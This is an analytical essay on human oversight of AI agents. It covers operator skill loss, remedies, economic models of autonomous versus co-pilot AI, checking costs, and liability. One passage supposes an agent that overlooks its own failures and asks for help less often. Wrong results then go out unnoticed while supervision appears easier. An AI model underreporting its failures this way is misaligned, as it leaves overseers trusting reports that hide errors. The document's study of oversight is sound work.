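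This matters for the choice of remedy, because practice should help if the cause is lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, as Bainbridge did, along with many other measures. Few of them have direct tests with people supervising agents:

| Remedy | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses, such as asking which assumption an approval rests on | Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with flawed plans | No reliable difference from the control group in the raw results |
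| Displays that restore awareness | Comparison of displays across the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis | No visible benefit after failures, but too few experiments to rule one out |
| Breaks and rotation between tasks | Mackworth's clock test | A half-hour break restored detection; the test did not cover rotation |
| Training people to notice their own lapses | Maier and colleagues' feedback on AI use | Fewer requests for answers and higher test scores |
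| Regular practice without AI | No close test with agents | Unknown |

The remedies also have drawbacks. Pauses take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Planting errors in an agent's output may also backfire. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors might damage a reviewer's trust less if she knows about them in advance.

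Another idea is to have people review some cases that the AI could have handled alone. Conklin and colleagues make such reviews compulsory in their design for submarines, to stop operators from approving everything the system does, but they haven't tested whether the reviews work. The routine cases could also become more harmless requests that people click through.

### Skills at a higher level

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns pages for someone to judge. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. But faster improvement could mean that people have to take over less often, so the lost skills would matter less.

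The reply is more persuasive if adapting means learning different skills. Few programmers can write machine code, and they rarely need to, because compilers translate their code reliably. A developer who supervises agents might likewise get worse at writing functions and better at setting goals, spotting risky plans and designing tests. Anthropic's usage data partly fit this, since people who knew their subject could hand over longer stretches of work even if they had never used the programming language.

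Higher-level judgement may still depend on lower-level experience. In the study of 20 professionals, only two recognised or deliberately avoided the circular error, both experienced data scientists. Someone who had only supervised agents might not know that such an error exists. Bainbridge raised this worry about the next generation of operators, and it applies more to a new graduate than to a developer with ten years of practice.

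Returning to step-level supervision would not obviously protect anyone's skills either. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so approving each step had not kept them attentive. Clicking "approve" also gives a developer little practice in finding a bug or choosing a fix. The operator's log had a similar problem, because people could fill it in without thinking about the plant.

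An experiment lasting several months could test these claims. Developers who already know how to program would be split into three groups. One would work with a co-pilot, one would supervise each step an agent takes, and one would supervise an agent's plans. Half of each group would also do one task a week without AI. At the start and end, everyone would diagnose a fault unaided, review a set of plans with known flaws, and take over a real task after an agent had failed at it.

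If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the agent users would get worse at all three tasks, especially without weekly practice. If people are replacing old skills with more useful ones, the agent users might take longer to diagnose a fault alone but would catch at least as many flawed plans as before. If those who approved every step lost as much skill as those who approved only plans, skill loss would be a poor reason to prefer step-level supervision.

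The experiment would also have to record how often agents fail in ways that only a person can repair. A skill that a developer needs once in five years may not be worth an afternoon of practice a week, unless the agent's failure would be disastrous without it. Newcomers would need a separate and longer study, since they still have to learn the skills that experienced developers are trying to keep.

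## Economic effects of letting AI work on its own

If an agent needs a person only for exceptions, one expert can supervise more work. This affects how much companies produce and what they pay different employees. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies both effects with a mathematical model that distinguishes AI co-pilots from AI co-workers.

### Workers and solvers

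The model starts with an economy without AI. Each person has a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1, and each project involves one problem of unknown difficulty. Someone with a *z* of 0.8 can solve 80% of problems alone. A project produces one unit of output if someone solves its problem, and nothing otherwise.

The less knowledgeable people become *workers*, who attempt projects, and the more knowledgeable become *solvers*, who help only when a worker is stuck. Each request for help takes a share *h* of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer.

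Suppose a project takes a worker one day and a request takes a quarter of the solver's day, so *h* is 0.25. If she supports *n* workers, she receives *n*(1 − *z*) requests a day, which take up *n* × *h*(1 − *z*) of her time. She is fully occupied when this equals 1, so the number of workers she can help is

*n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]*

If the workers solve 80% of problems alone, she can support 20 of them, because four get stuck on an average day and helping them takes all her time. This is similar to the fan-out formula for agents.

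If the solver can handle 95% of problems, her team finishes 19 projects a day instead of 16. Working alone, she would finish 0.95 of a project a day, so the economy gains when she leaves routine work to others. The best solvers also support the best workers, who need less help, which makes larger teams possible.

### Who gains from a co-worker or a co-pilot

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. *Autonomous* AI can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including attempting projects as a co-worker or advising human workers as a co-pilot. *Non-autonomous* AI can only be a co-pilot. An expert who helps AI co-workers when they get stuck is supervising by exception.

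Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with co-pilots because autonomous agents can take on projects that people have no time for. A co-pilot can work only when it has a person to advise, so some computing power stays idle.

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can apply their expertise to many projects by supervising cheap AI workers. Less knowledgeable people have to compete with those AI workers, and they may also get worse help because the best experts move to supervising AI. But if the AI is capable enough, less knowledgeable people also gain, since they can ask it for advice or keep a larger share of what their team produces.

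AI that can only be a co-pilot benefits the least knowledgeable people most. It helps them solve harder problems without competing for their projects, and its advice is cheap because the computing power has no better use. Experts do worse than they would with autonomous AI, because they have no AI workers to supervise and may have to compete with AI in giving advice.

An earlier version of the paper, by Ide and Talamàs, compares the two kinds of AI in an example where AI can solve 55% of problems. A request takes half as long as a project, and people's knowledge varies evenly from 0 to 1. Solving the model's equations for this case gives the following wages, measured in completed projects:

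| | No AI | Co-pilot only | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Person who knows as much as the AI | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Autonomous AI lowers wages at the bottom and in the middle, but the least knowledgeable person would gain if the AI could solve more than about 71% of problems. Average wages rise only slightly. More than 90% of the extra output goes to the owners of computing power, since many AI agents work without human help.

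Ide and Talamàs argue that the distinction between co-pilots and co-workers could explain conflicting evidence about AI and jobs. In experiments, AI assistants have often helped the least experienced workers most, for example in customer support. But after the release of ChatGPT, postings for entry-level office jobs fell while postings for executives rose. The experiments tested co-pilots, whereas employers may have been hiring with AI co-workers in mind. The job postings are weak evidence for this explanation, because interest rates also rose sharply around that time and affected hiring.

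### Scarce computing power and limits on autonomy

These results depend on how much computing power is available. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more than enough to keep every human expert busy, but not enough to attempt every worthwhile project. Renting an agent therefore costs as much as the value of what it could produce alone. People who know less than the AI still have jobs because there are always more projects.

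If computing power outgrew the supply of projects, autonomous AI would put everyone less knowledgeable than itself out of work. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs* gives the example of a healthcare system with enough computing power for AI to screen every medical issue on its own. Only staff more knowledgeable than the AI would keep their jobs.

Garicano (2025) explains in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that this would not happen if AI could only be a co-pilot. Every project would still need a person, and wages would become more equal because everyone would have the same free, highly capable adviser. He points to radiology, where AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their wages are at record highs. Legal liability and the variation between real cases still keep a person involved in each one.

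Garicano also argues that companies can create more projects, though they have to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. If this costs less than the AI's work is worth, companies keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again. For example, if the AI produces an average of 0.8 units per task, and preparing and checking the task costs 0.3, an agent is worth 0.5, and human time that saves or improves on an agent's work still has value. If preparation and checking cost 0.8 or more, companies stop creating tasks, so cheaper checking protects jobs in this model.

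A government that limits AI to advising people therefore gives up some output in exchange for lower inequality. It could instead allow autonomous AI and compensate those who lose from it, perhaps with a tax on income from computing power. The extra output would in principle be enough to fund this compensation, but the model doesn't show whether a government would provide it.

The model is less informative about rules that require human approval, because an agent that needs permission for every command is still a co-worker. Such a rule could take up experts' time without returning any projects to the least knowledgeable workers. Ide and Talamàs expect the real effects of AI to fall between their two extremes, since most systems have some autonomy.

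### When every output needs a check

In the model, a worker always knows when she has failed, so the solver can ignore the other projects, which have succeeded. But an AI agent may deliver a wrong answer without detecting the error.

Suppose the solver has to check every output, and each check, including any repair, takes the same time *h* as a request for help. The share of problems that workers solve alone no longer affects her time, so the formula becomes *n* = 1 / *h*. If *h* is 0.25, she can support 4 workers instead of 20.

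Better AI doesn't reduce a supervisor's work if she checks everything. If agents improved from solving 80% of problems to solving 90%, a supervisor who handled only the problems they couldn't solve could oversee 40 agents instead of 20. A supervisor who checked everything could still oversee only 4.

Checking AI agents' work might not be worth an expert's time. Four agents that solve 80% of problems finish 3.2 projects a day on their own, and 3.8 with an expert who can solve 95%. She adds 0.6 projects, but she could finish 0.95 by working alone. Checking becomes worthwhile if undetected mistakes do enough harm. For example, if each one destroyed as much value as a successful project creates, her checks would be worth 1.4 projects a day.

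Checking may also be quicker than solving. If each check takes 5% of her day and each failure takes another 25% to fix, she can supervise 10 agents. She could supervise more by checking only a sample of their work, but some mistakes would then get through.

An agent that overlooks its own failures can make supervision seem easier. Suppose agents solve 80% of problems and ask for help with only half of the rest. The expert receives half as many requests per agent, so she can supervise 40 agents instead of 20. A manager who looked only at that number would see an improvement, but four wrong results a day now go out unnoticed, and the success rate falls from 95% to 87.5%.

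Companies might respond to the need for checking by changing whom they hire. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose workers use AI for some problems beyond their own knowledge. In the model, if managers have to validate AI-assisted work, each manager can sometimes support more workers than before, even though checking is expensive. The expense leads the firm to hire more knowledgeable workers, who use AI less and need less help.

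Ide and Talamàs also leave out fatigue. Their solver works every minute of the day, and her hundredth request takes no longer than her first. If tiredness made requests take 20% longer on average, she could support about 17 workers instead of 20, even if her error rate stayed the same. She would also handle only problems that someone else had failed to solve. In the model, this is a good use of an expert, but it would leave her without routine work, which might have given her some rest.

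*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that designers need to know how many agents an expert can reliably oversee "without excessive fatigue" and with an acceptable error rate. It says the number will probably depend on the goal and the field. Economists could include fatigue by letting *h* and the solver's error rate rise during the day, but they would need measurements of how quickly each rises.

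### The argument for collaboration

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) argues that companies should build AI to collaborate with experts when full automation is out of reach. It compares imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. When an automatic system still needs an expert as a fail-safe, the expert gets out of practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

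Their main example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand and faced at least 19 warning and caution messages. The plane itself was working, but the pilots put it into a stall and failed to recover.

Autor and Manyika prefer tools like the head-up display, which shows a pilot the plane's direction and speed in her line of sight while she flies. If the display fails during a landing, she already has her hands on the controls. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots use these displays than when they use automatic landing systems. A collaborative tool also doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful, because it doesn't replace the user's expertise.

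However, AI tools have to be designed for collaboration. In a study of radiologists, an AI tool performed better than two-thirds of them, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overruled the AI when it was confident and followed it when it was uncertain. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, because it was built to read scans in place of a radiologist, without the patient's history or any way to discuss a disagreement. But the radiologists still made the diagnoses, so the study is also evidence that keeping an expert in charge doesn't guarantee good use of AI.

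Autor and Manyika's best evidence for collaboration is a study of 2,133 medical cases. Doctors who reviewed suggestions from AI models diagnosed 15% to 20% more cases correctly than an AI model alone, and about 85% more than doctors alone. These figures measure accuracy, but a hospital would also need to know how much of the doctors' time the reviews took. Autor and Manyika acknowledge that checking every AI suggestion can cancel out the time saved, so their proposal has the same difficulty as the solver with four agents.

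They wrote in August 2025 that AI probably wouldn't be ready to cross the canyon for most of the next decade. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this forecast now looks too cautious for many tasks. Manyika works at Google, which develops both collaborative and autonomous AI, so his employer's interest doesn't clearly favour either side.

### One check for several steps

The best reply to the canyon argument is that little is often lost when an attempt fails. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps that a person or an AI system can carry out. For example, an AI system might find data, analyse it and draft a report, while a person checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a sequence a *chain*. If the report is wrong, the AI tries again.

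A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it needs only one check per attempt. In one of their examples, the three steps have these costs, with the units treated here as minutes:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to instruct the AI and check one attempt | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If a person has to check every AI step, the best choice is to do the first two steps by hand and give only the third to the AI. The AI needs 1 / 0.9 attempts on average, so the third step takes 4.4 minutes and the whole job takes 35.4 minutes.

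If the AI does all three steps, a person checks only the final result, which takes 4 minutes per attempt. Each attempt has a 26% chance of success (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the task takes about four attempts on average, or only 15.6 minutes of the person's time. The AI does the second step even though a person does it better, because stopping for a person would interrupt the chain of AI steps.

An AI system that fails three times out of four can therefore cut the time a person spends on a task by more than half. Requiring a check after every step would remove the whole saving, so the example is a strong economic argument for checking results instead of steps. Some evidence suggests that companies already work this way. Demirer and colleagues found that AI-executed steps cluster in workflows, and that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighbouring steps.

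The argument depends heavily on how long a final check takes. Demirer and colleagues assume that a three-step result takes no longer to check than the last step alone. Even if the check took 9 minutes instead of 4, the chain would still be slightly quicker. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes instead that a person has to inspect at least some fixed share of an agent's output unless she trusts the agent completely, so checking time grows in proportion to the size of the task. Learning how far to trust the agent also takes experience. If checking time grows this way, longer chains save less time, though they may still spare her some interruptions.

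The check also has to be accurate. In the example, about three-quarters of attempts are wrong. If the person caught 90% of the wrong ones and accepted all the right ones, about 22% of the results she accepted would be wrong, compared with about 1% if she used the AI only for the third step. Each new attempt is another chance for her to miss a mistake, and after rejecting three bad reports she may read the fourth less carefully.

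Chaining therefore suits work where checks are easy and accurate and mistakes can be reversed, such as the dark-mode fix. Autor and Manyika's argument is much stronger for work like piloting Flight 447, where an expert has to step in at once and cannot try again.

### The incentive to skip checks

Companies may check AI work less than would be best for society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of checking it can fall only so far because checking depends on human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, companies gain from using unverified work because other people bear part of the risk. Output rises, but some of it is less useful than it looks.

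Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check the work, for the same reason Bainbridge worried about the next generation of operators. Using AI to check AI could help, but two systems with the same blind spots may make the same mistake and give people false confidence.

Their model doesn't show how fast the gap will grow. Checking can take less effort when people design work to be easy to verify, for example with automated tests or proofs that a computer can check. This is harder to do for legal advice or business strategy, where it may take years to find out that a decision was bad.

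Governments could give companies a stronger reason to check their AI systems' work by making them pay for the harm those systems cause. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare liability for AI developers with liability for the operators who use their systems. In their model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI. An operator with 40 agents and no time to read their work might pay for the damage without preventing any of it.
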